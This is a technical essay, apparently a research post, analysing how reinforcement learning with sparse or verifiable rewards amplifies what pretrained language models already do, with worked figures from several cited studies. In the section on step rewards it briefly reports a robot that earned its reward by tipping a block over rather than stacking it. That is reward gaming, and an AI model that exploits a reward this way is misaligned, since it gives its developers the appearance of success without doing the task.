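Policy gradients work poorly when the number of possible responses is very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible responses of 20 tokens. Suppose only one is correct. A network that gives every token equal probability will produce it with probability $10^{-100}$. If pretraining has raised the probability of each correct token to 50%, given the correct tokens before it, the whole response appears about once in a million attempts. At 90% per token, it appears 12% of the time. Length also makes the gradient noisier after the first success, because a single score must evaluate more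 token choices.

The average number of attempts before a success depends on the success rate, not on the number of weights. A network with a million weights and one with a trillion need the same number of attempts, on average, if their success rates are equal. After a success, backpropagation computes the change for every weight in a single backward pass. In practice the larger network usually needs fewer attempts, because it learned to predict text better.

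*Random search over weights* changes all the weights slightly at random, runs the model and keeps the change if the score improves. Its difficulty depends strongly on the number of weights, while the length of the response matters only through the score. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction captures on average $1/d$ of the squared length of the gradient, so estimating the gradient from scores alone takes on the order of $d$ trials. With 7 billion weights, a random step is almost perpendicular to the useful one. Pretrained networks may need fewer trials if only a few directions affect the score. The estimate of $d$ trials also assumes that the score rises gradually towards a good solution. If the score is zero everywhere except in one small region, the chance of hitting that region at random shrinks exponentially with $d$.

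### What a good base model saves

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a model with poor coverage has no cheap way out in general. They count two costs separately: how many responses an algorithm samples, and how many of those it submits for a reward. They measure coverage by the worst ratio between the best policy $\pi^\star$ and the base model:

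$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

The best policy here is the one with the highest reward after subtracting a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. So with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy makes no response more than about 22,000 times as likely as the base model does.

The worst case in their proof has one prompt and a single good response, to which the base model gives a low probability. An algorithm can sample from the base model until that response turns up, which takes roughly $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws. Or it can try different weights and hope that one setting makes the good response likely. But the weights have to point in nearly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of adjustable weights $d$. So unless the algorithm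 submits at least an eighth of all possible responses for a reward, the number of samples it needs is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C_{\text{cov}}\right\}$$

The first term is the cost of searching through weights, and the second reflects the limit set by the KL penalty.

Poor coverage need not increase the number of reward evaluations an algorithm uses. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which draws many pairs of responses from the base model but scores a pair only if it differs enough from those already scored. It then uses the scores to estimate the reward, and uses that estimate to choose what to sample next. Poor coverage still means drawing many samples, but few of them need checking. This helps when checking is slow or needs a person. In RLVR, where GRPO scores every rollout, checking often takes little compute, so reducing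 the number of checks saves less.

They also show that better use of partial responses could greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose the best policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the base model does. Over 100 tokens, the ratio for the whole response can reach $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. If an algorithm can return to a half-finished response and try other continuations, the computation it needs can depend on the factor of 2 instead, even though the reward still comes only at the end. The proof requires that the best policy have a simple form at each token, and the guarantees for both algorithms cover only models in which training adjusts a final linear layer.

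### Teaching a model one sentence

The researchers behind *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* built an actual case of a single hidden response. They picked a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates, and gave a reward only if the model's output contained it. They also made versions of each model in which fine-tuning had raised the quotation's probability, and others in which it had pushed the probability down to almost nothing. The unmodified models gave these results, each from 10,000 samples:

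| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The versions with a raised probability started between 8% and 43% and all ended above 92%. The suppressed versions all started at zero and stayed there. Qwen3-8B is the largest model in the table and learned nothing, so size did not make up for the lack of an initial success. The researchers describe Qwen3-1.7B as having failed entirely, but their table shows a twentyfold increase, so the division between success and failure is less clear than they suggest.

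They then replaced the pass-or-fail reward with one based on edit distance, the number of small changes that would turn the output into the quotation. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. A second experiment used a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9%. It reached 10.2% when rewarded only for the correct answer, and 92.2% when another model also gave credit for each of five intermediate results.

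The results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with vanishing support in the base model. The two successes started from about 0.5% and 4%. The suppressed version on the AIME problem never produced a correct final answer under either reward, although it learned to earn partial credit and its average reward rose to about 0.6.

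The rarity of correct answers alone doesn't explain the AIME result either. At a 4% success rate, nearly half of all groups of 16 would contain both correct and incorrect answers, and Qwen2-7B learned the quotation from a slightly lower starting rate. Perhaps the correct answers came from varied or faulty reasoning, so reinforcing them didn't teach the model a method. The denser reward also added outside information, since its five milestones came from the solution to that one problem.

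### Why AlphaZero could start from nothing

AlphaZero seems to contradict all this, because it started with random weights and got only one result per game.

AlphaZero, though, had an opponent of its own strength. In self-play, every decisive game has a winner, however badly both sides play, so AlphaZero could earn a reward before it was good at chess. The problem also got harder at the same rate as AlphaZero improved. A walker alone on a plain has neither advantage.

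DeepMind also gave AlphaZero the rules. Before each move in training, AlphaZero used them to run 800 simulations of how the game might continue. Its network learned to predict which moves this search had favoured and who eventually won, so every position supplied a detailed target in addition to the game's result. Near the end of a game, the search can find a winning move directly. The network learns to recognise such positions, and later searches can aim for them from a few moves further back, so information about the result spreads backwards through the game.

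*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) gives evidence of how much a known model of the environment helps. A standard tree search that could try out moves in the Atari emulator easily outscored DQN, DeepMind's early Atari player, which learned without planning. Irpan grants that this comparison is unfair to DQN, but it is relevant here because the search had a model of the environment and DQN did not. Even Rainbow, a much improved DQN, needed about 83 hours of play to match typical human scores in games that most people pick up in minutes.

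MuZero is a harder case for porby's argument because DeepMind didn't supply rules for its search. MuZero learned to predict the rewards, the likely winner and the good moves that its planning required. Byrnes is right that a system can build some of its own guidance this way, but MuZero still needed rewards to learn from. In board games it got them through self-play, and most Atari games award points often. DeepMind reported a score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get through a long series of moves before scoring.

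A language model solving a mathematics problem has no opponent that improves alongside it and no short list of legal moves. Formal mathematics is closer to a board game because software can check each step of a proof, but the check doesn't show which step to try.

### Reward instead of text

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating human text is running out as a source of new abilities. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long-running interaction with the world, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results or a user's heart rate. This is compatible with the argument about distant rewards, because many of these measurements would arrive throughout an agent's life and the agents would plan with world models. One of their main examples, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, combines AlphaZero's algorithm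 with a pretrained language model.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, object to next-token pretraining itself. They point out that most text gives people's conclusions without the reasoning behind them, so a network can reduce its loss by learning surface patterns. They suspect that this leaves the network at a local optimum, where no small change improves it, and that later reinforcement learning can't easily move it away. They draw an analogy to DeepMind's AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games and was later surpassed by AlphaZero.

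Han and colleagues tested the idea in Go on a 9×9 board. One agent learned from reward alone. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players, then trained on reward with a KL penalty for moving away from that imitation. The reward-only agent won 66% of games against the second agent when the penalty coefficient was 0.1, and 92% when it was 0.5. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, the two approaches could end up at the same policy. They argue that language models need the penalty because otherwise the models drift into gibberish that still earns a high reward. That is less of a problem when answers are checked automatically, and the DAPO recipe drops the penalty. A 9×9 board also has at most 81 places to play, so learning from scratch is feasible there but not for language.

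Their experiment with a language model used multiple-choice questions about perpendicular vectors. Qwen 1.5B initially scored 89% on the test questions, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%. When SFT on questions and bare answers came first, the score after reinforcement learning was 80%, despite a perfect score on the training questions. SFT had taught the model to answer immediately, so there were no intermediate steps for the reward to reinforce. This is a good reason to be careful with answer-only examples, but it is weak evidence about pretraining because both versions started from a pretrained model.

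Han and colleagues agree with porby about the search problem. They consider reinforcement learning from scratch infeasible with a vocabulary of some 40,000 tokens. They propose to guide the search with artificial tasks instead of human text, starting with tasks that need only a few tokens and gradually raising the difficulty and the vocabulary. They would then keep the middle layers of the network and attach new input and output layers for language. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether reasoning learned this way would carry over to language.

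### Making the signal denser

Han and colleagues propose a *curriculum*, an ordering of tasks from easy to hard. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will then solve the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. But if a developer supplies the first nine steps of a known solution, the model succeeds one time in five. Once training has made the last step reliable, the developer can supply only eight steps, and so on back to the beginning. No stage needs more than about five attempts per success. Without a known solution, the developer can start with one-step problems instead. If practice raises the model's accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the ten-step problem about 60% of the time. Starting with short problems works only if the skills learned on them carry over to long ones.

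*Step rewards* give credit for progress within an attempt, so training can increase the reward without improving the result. Irpan describes an experiment in which a robot had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward for lifting depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. Rewarding only the finished stack would avoid this, but he notes that such a reward is often too sparse to learn from. The film quotation experiment had a milder version of the same problem. A model that already produced the quotation fairly often ended up less accurate with the edit-distance reward than with the pass-or-fail one, probably because a near miss scored almost as well as the exact words.

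Developers can also derive step rewards from final results by sampling many completions of a partial solution and measuring how often the completions succeed. If 30% succeed before a certain step and 60% after it, that step has an advantage of +0.3. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that rewarding exact advantages leads to the same best policy as the original reward, whichever policy generates the completions. Rewarding the success rates themselves can favor the wrong path, since a path that has high success rates for many steps and then fails can collect more total reward than one that has low rates until the end and succeeds. Both methods need some completions to succeed, because otherwise every estimated success rate and advantage is zero.

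Jia and colleagues' main theorem concerns learning from a fixed set of attempts, each with only a total score. A learner can look for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. Suppose the first step is A or B, the second is C or D, and the totals are 2 for AC, 1 for AD, 1 for BC and 0 for BD. Then A is worth one point more than B, and C one point more than D, although nobody scored the individual steps. The theorem shows that the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps (as the cube, in their bound), provided that every situation and action that matters appears often enough in the data.

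The example depends on C being the same step whether it follows A or B. That is reasonable for board positions, which a player can reach by different routes. In a language model, the situation is the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the token level, their condition essentially becomes coverage of whole responses. A network may still treat equivalent beginnings alike and get some of the benefit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Also, if every total is zero, the obvious fit assigns zero value to every step.

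Once a model has some successes, labeling individual steps seems to save a moderate amount of data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers trained reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, then used each model to pick the best of 500 new solutions. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data, though the labels came from a larger reward model and the experiment tested the selection of answers, not reinforcement learning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, estimates that learning to check a 20-step chain takes about 6.7 times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, and a 100-step chain about 22 times as many. These factors are tiny compared with the factor of ten million in the curriculum example. Most of the difficulty with a distant reward is therefore in getting the first success, rather than in working out which step led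 to it.

*Distillation* gives the densest signal. A student model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model gives to each token. The teacher can write the text, or the student can write it and have the teacher evaluate each token, so that even a failed rollout provides a correction at every token. But the teacher must already be able to solve the problem, so distillation can't supply a solution to a problem that no model has solved.

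## How a reward re-weights what the model already does

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and developers reward it for solving the problem. If they also add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, a short formula gives the best possible policy, and therefore how far the reward can raise the success rate. The formula assumes unlimited samples and a network that can represent any distribution. Real training has neither, but the formula makes the idea of amplification precise.

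### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before reward training and $r(y)$ the reward for response $y$. Developers want the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes departures from $\pi_0$ more costly. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over responses from $\pi$, so the two terms merge into one average:

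$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because over all responses it adds up to some number $Z$ instead of one. Dividing by $Z$ fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. The remaining divergence is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory.

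The new probability of a response is therefore proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest, the odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 148 for $\beta = 0.2$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$:

| Success rate before | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
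| 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
| one in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% |

Halving $\beta$ squares the factor, so in theory a weak enough penalty makes any solution common. At $\beta = 0.07$, even the one-in-a-million solution would have a probability above 50%. But the formula doesn't account for sampling, and it would take about a million rollouts to find that solution once.

The probability of every correct response is multiplied by the same factor. If a model solves a problem by algebra 0.9% of the time and by geometry 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy for $\beta = 0.2$ solves it by algebra 54% of the time and by geometry 6% of the time.

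### Reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian posterior, where the starting model is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood of some piece of evidence.

For this to work, the likelihood can't exceed one, so we subtract 1 from every reward, which doesn't change the optimum. When $\beta = 0.2$, the evidence is then like approval from a checker that approves every correct response and a fraction $e^{-5}$, or 0.67%, of incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 responses from a model with a 1% success rate, the checker approves all 100 correct ones and about 67 of the 9,900 incorrect ones. An approved response is therefore correct 60% of the time, which matches the table.

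As $\beta$ shrinks, the checker approaches perfect accuracy and $\pi^*$ approaches the starting model *conditioned* on the response being correct. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear. Conditioning removes every response that contains a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

### What the support argument proves

If reward training only conditions the base model, it can't produce anything the base model would never write. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *The Invisible Leash*. A response with a probability of exactly zero never appears in a rollout, so no reward reinforces it and its probability stays at zero. They conclude that, as the number of samples grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's.

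The trouble is that language models don't assign exact zeros. The last layer of the network gives each token a score $z_i$, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential of any finite number is positive. Apart from rounding in the hardware, every token and every response therefore has a nonzero probability. A token that scores 20 points below the most likely token still has about two billionths of that token's probability. For such a model, the theorem rules nothing out, and pass@k tends to 100% for both models as k grows, on any problem that has a correct response.

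Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a small threshold, for example one in 10,000. This gives a more useful notion, *effective support* (they call it empirical support), which is the set of responses likely enough to turn up within a feasible number of samples. But re-weighting can raise a response above such a threshold. With $\beta = 0.2$, it raises a correct response's probability from one in 20,000 to 0.7%.

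One version of the paper does limit the probability that a single update can give to a response from below the threshold. With $\beta = 0.2$ and no deliberate exploration, that limit is below 100% only if earlier training moved the model by less than about 0.00002 in KL divergence. Raising a success rate from 1% to 60% moves it by about 2.1, so the limit doesn't constrain a training run that works.

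Sampling can't determine what was outside the support either. Wu and colleagues gave several of their models 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem, and a model that failed every attempt could still have a success rate as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. Re-weighting with $\beta = 0.2$ would raise that to about 5%. They also used top-p sampling, a common setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step. This sets the probability of those tokens to zero, so some problems that looked out of reach may have been solvable under plain sampling.

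In their experiments, RLVR generally lost more problems than it gained. One model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 36 and lost 163. The formula can't explain the losses. An appendix to the paper proves that re-weighting a fixed base model never lowers the chance of a correct response, so it never lowers pass@k for any $k$. Real training must differ from the formula in some way.

### Where training departs from the formula

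Unlike the formula, training can only reinforce the responses it samples. In a group of 64 rollouts, the algebra solution from the earlier example turns up at least once 44% of the time, and the geometry solution 6% of the time. Even averaged over many groups, the common solution gains more. Suppose that each response has its own adjustable score, as in a softmax, and that there is no KL penalty. The policy gradient then raises the score of a correct response in proportion to its current probability. If we treat all wrong answers as one response, then by the time the success rate reaches 60%, algebra has a probability of 59.4% and geometry has 0.6%, compared with the 6% that the formula gave geometry.

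With a KL penalty, the optimal policy still has the original nine-to-one ratio, so further training could restore it. Without one, every policy that is always correct earns the full reward, whether or not it ever uses geometry. Wu and colleagues describe training without a penalty as restricting the base model to its correct responses. The optimal policy approaches that restriction as the penalty shrinks to zero, but the reward alone does not favor it over any other policy that is always correct.

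Korbak and colleagues argued that maximising reward alone causes this kind of narrowing, because the model collapses onto a few high-scoring texts. They pointed out that other methods, which minimise a KL divergence and are not reinforcement learning, work well, and concluded that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. RLVR has since weakened their case. DAPO has no KL penalty, yet Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 43% to 61% after DAPO training. The model's final answers became less varied, with their entropy falling from 1.61 to 0.61, but some of that drop is expected when a model gets more answers right.

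Dropping the KL penalty may also matter less than it seems. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point, and PPO already limits the size of each update.

The formula also treats every prompt separately and lets the probability of each response change freely. In a network, all prompts and responses share the same weights, so training on easy problems can make the solution to a hard one more or less likely, even if that solution never appeared in a rollout. The one-in-a-million row of the table is therefore not an upper limit for a model that trains on thousands of related problems.

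### Sharpening a base model without training

A developer can get responses from a target distribution by training the model towards it, or by leaving the model unchanged and sampling from it differently. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed the sampling and used no reward. They raised the base model's probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescaled, so that a response twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. The resulting distribution is the same as the optimum above when the reward is the base model's own log-probability and $\beta = 1/3$.

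The usual way to favour likely text is to lower the *temperature*, which applies the power to one token at a time and gives a different result from applying it to whole responses. Suppose the first token is A with probability 40% and B with probability 60%. A has only one continuation, while B has three equally likely ones, so each response that starts with B has a probability of 20%. Squaring the probabilities token by token raises B to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses raises A to 57%, because A leads to the most likely complete response. Karan and Du think that applying the power to whole responses helps with reasoning, where an attractive early step can lead to several mediocre continuations.

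Nobody can list all possible responses to do the rescaling, so they used a standard approximation, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the two versions. Accept the new one with a probability that depends on how likely the base model finds each version, corrected for how easily the rewriting step produces it.
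4. Repeat the rewriting about ten times, then go on to the next block.

They compared this *power sampling* with GRPO, which they ran on the training problems of the MATH dataset. MATH500 consists of 500 competition problems from the same dataset, HumanEval is the set of programming problems written to test Codex, and GPQA has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The scores are for a single final answer, in per cent:

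| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
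| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling recovers 25 of the 29 points that GRPO gained. Low temperature alone recovers 19, so much of GRPO's apparent benefit comes from comparing it with plain sampling. Power sampling beats GRPO on all three HumanEval comparisons, but the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. The 60-point gap for Phi mostly reflects a poor GRPO run, which barely improved MATH500 and made HumanEval worse. The two Qwen models have identical plain-sampling scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which looks like a copying error. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges general helpfulness, power sampling beat GRPO for all three models.

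This is good evidence for amplification on problems of this difficulty. The sampler receives no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement comes from what was already in the model. However, on MATH500 it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and this extra computation recurs with every answer, whereas GRPO training is done once.

The Qwen models already solved about half of MATH500 on a single plain attempt, so the experiment doesn't test rare solutions. Sharpening also helps only if correct responses tend to be likelier than wrong ones. If a model gives one wrong response with a probability of 60% and one correct response with 40%, raising both probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing reduces the correct one to 16%. A verifiable reward with $\beta = 0.2$ instead raises it from 40% to 99%. Reward training can therefore do more than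 sharpen. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, it raised the probability of correct moves that the starting policy almost never chose on hard puzzles.

### How rare long solutions take over

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, constructed a task on which next-token training fails but a short period of reinforcement learning afterward succeeds, even though it teaches no new skill. The task is to find the *parity* of a string of bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, so someone who knows 49 of 50 bits can still only guess the parity. A network that must answer immediately gets almost no signal from partial progress, and theorists believe that learning to answer this way takes exponentially many examples. Learning to keep a running parity,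 one bit at a time, is easy.

A share $p$ of the training examples were long and included every running parity, while the rest gave only the final answer. With 50 bits and $p = 25\%$, small transformers learned to write correct long responses, and did so 25% of the time. The other 75% of the time they guessed the final answer, and half of those guesses were right, so their accuracy under ordinary sampling was 62.5%.

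Under *greedy decoding*, where the software always takes the likeliest token, accuracy stayed around 50% even after more than ten million examples. Long responses begin with the first bit of the input, and a short answer happens to equal that bit half the time. The likeliest first token is therefore always the first bit. After it, the probability that the response continues is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

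which is 40% for $p = 25\%$. Stopping is likelier, so the model gives the first bit as its whole answer. Continuing becomes the likelier choice only when $p$ exceeds one third, and the transformers' greedy accuracy did jump at about that point.

STaR, the simplest method that Tsilivis and colleagues used to reward correct responses, samples responses from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with the usual next-token loss. It keeps all the long responses but only half of the short ones. The share of long responses among those kept is again $2p/(1+p)$, so their odds double in every round. One round raises the share from 25% to 40%, which is enough for greedy decoding to switch to long responses and solve the task perfectly. Starting from 1%, this takes six rounds. Responses also get longer, although the reward depends only on correctness.

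This doubling repeats because the network can't learn to give correct short answers. After each round, its short answers are guesses again and half of them fail, so the reward ends up reinforcing the choice to write out the steps. Under the formula for $\pi^*$, conditioning on correctness once would leave a mixture of long and short responses that were all correct, so further rounds would change nothing.

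Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the method works for a chain of simple linear predictors when the reward checks every step. The training it needs grows only polynomially with the number of bits, provided long examples are not exponentially rare. In the transformer experiments, GRPO and a basic policy-gradient method also reached 100% accuracy, even when the reward checked only the final answer.

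"Failure" here partly depends on greedy decoding, since a quarter of the sampled responses were already perfect. The improvement is still useful, but next-token training had already taught the model how to solve the task, which was the hard part. When GRPO started too early, responses grew longer without becoming reliably correct. Reinforcement learning also depended on earlier next-token training in a second task, multiplication, where the long examples showed the working of the school method. With five-digit numbers and 25% long examples, greedy accuracy rose from near zero to nearly perfect. With seven-digit numbers and 10% long examples, the model never learned the long method from next-token training in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning could not amplify it.

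Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, with worked solutions in only 5% of the examples. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on worked solutions for every problem. It then kept improving, and its responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. They suspect that by this stage it was drawing on its original pretraining.

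## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems the base model cannot

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known evidence that rewards alone can produce advanced reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first using SFT. They rewarded correct final answers (for programs, passing the tests) and following a fixed response format. The model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 responses reached 86.7%. An early summary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives the final pass@1 as 71.0%.

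Guo and colleagues left out supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried, and that reinforcement learning without them would let new reasoning abilities emerge.

A rise in pass@1 can't show whether reinforcement learning added new abilities. DeepSeek-V3-Base averaged 15.6% on AIME. If it solved every problem at that rate, 16 attempts per problem would have solved 93% of them, and reinforcement learning only made those solutions more frequent. If it always solved about five of the 30 problems and never solved the rest, R1-Zero learned to solve about 19 new ones.

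Guo and colleagues' account of the base model somewhat supports the first possibility. They write that its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out and improve. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

The training run generated 5.3 million rollouts (10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question). But it went through the question set only 1.6 times, so each question got about 26 rollouts on average. A question with a 1% success rate would have a 77% chance of getting no correct rollout. Any gains on such questions therefore had to come largely from training on other questions.

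A direct test would be to draw many samples per problem from the base model and the RL-trained model, then compare their pass@k. Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on smaller models.

### Curves that cross

They mostly used reward-trained models that other groups had released, and compared each one with the model it started from:

| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
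| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics benchmarks range from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions. All the starting models in mathematics were base models, but those in the other two areas had already been fine-tuned, because reinforcement learning directly from a base model tends to be unstable there.

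Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and allowed most models up to 16,384 tokens per response. On the mathematics benchmarks they drew 128 samples per problem, or 1,024 for the hardest sets. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, with no worked examples. Base models often respond to such a prompt with badly formatted text or nonsense, so omitting examples probably lowered their scores.

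With one attempt per problem, the reward-trained models scored higher than their base models on every benchmark. As the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On the AIME, two of the strongest reward-trained models of the time, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still lost the lead. The pattern was the same on the programming and image tests.

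Reinforcement learning can make a model far better on one attempt but worse on 256. In an invented example, a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and the other three never. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to 63%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model could solve only seven.

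| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 16 | 56% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 70% |

The trained model's curve is flat because a second attempt rarely helps on problems the model nearly always solves or never solves. Yue and colleagues found the same shift in real success rates. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100% or of zero, and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%.

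They also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On the AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems, and its reward-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Crossing curves don't rule out new solutions. If the invented example had an eleventh problem that the base model never solves and the trained model solves 90% of the time, then at 256 attempts the base model would solve ten of the eleven problems (91%) and the trained model eight (73%). The curves would still cross, even though the trained model had learned to solve a new problem, because pass@k measures only the balance of gains and losses.

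### Why the losses occur

Since re-weighting alone never lowers pass@k, the losses must come from how training works in practice. One possible cause is that the model's responses become less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the loss.

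The same study also tested a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. In theory a KL penalty protects rare correct solutions, but this one was probably too weak to do so, because the optimal policy could still raise the odds of a correct response by a factor of $e^{1000}$. It is unclear why the penalty made pass@128 worse. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 helped a little, though that run was short.

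Yue and colleagues suggest a more general reason. Pretraining makes the first successes possible, but it also determines which responses the model samples. A response very unlike those the base model usually produces is usually nonsense and gets no reward, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does.

### Are the trained model's solutions already in the base model?

Yue and colleagues concluded that all the reasoning paths their trained models used were already present in the base models. They based this on perplexity as well as the curves. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version, then computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they look like text the base model tends to write.

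This perplexity result is weaker evidence than it seems, even apart from the tiny sample. Perplexity averages over tokens, and a solution may depend on one unusual step. If a 1,000-token response contains one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that token adds 13.8 to the total loss but only 0.014 to the average. Perplexity rises by about 1.4%, too little to notice in a plot, even though the base model would almost never take that step.

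Their comparison with distillation is more informative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every $k$ they tested. So pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and further training doesn't necessarily narrow that range.

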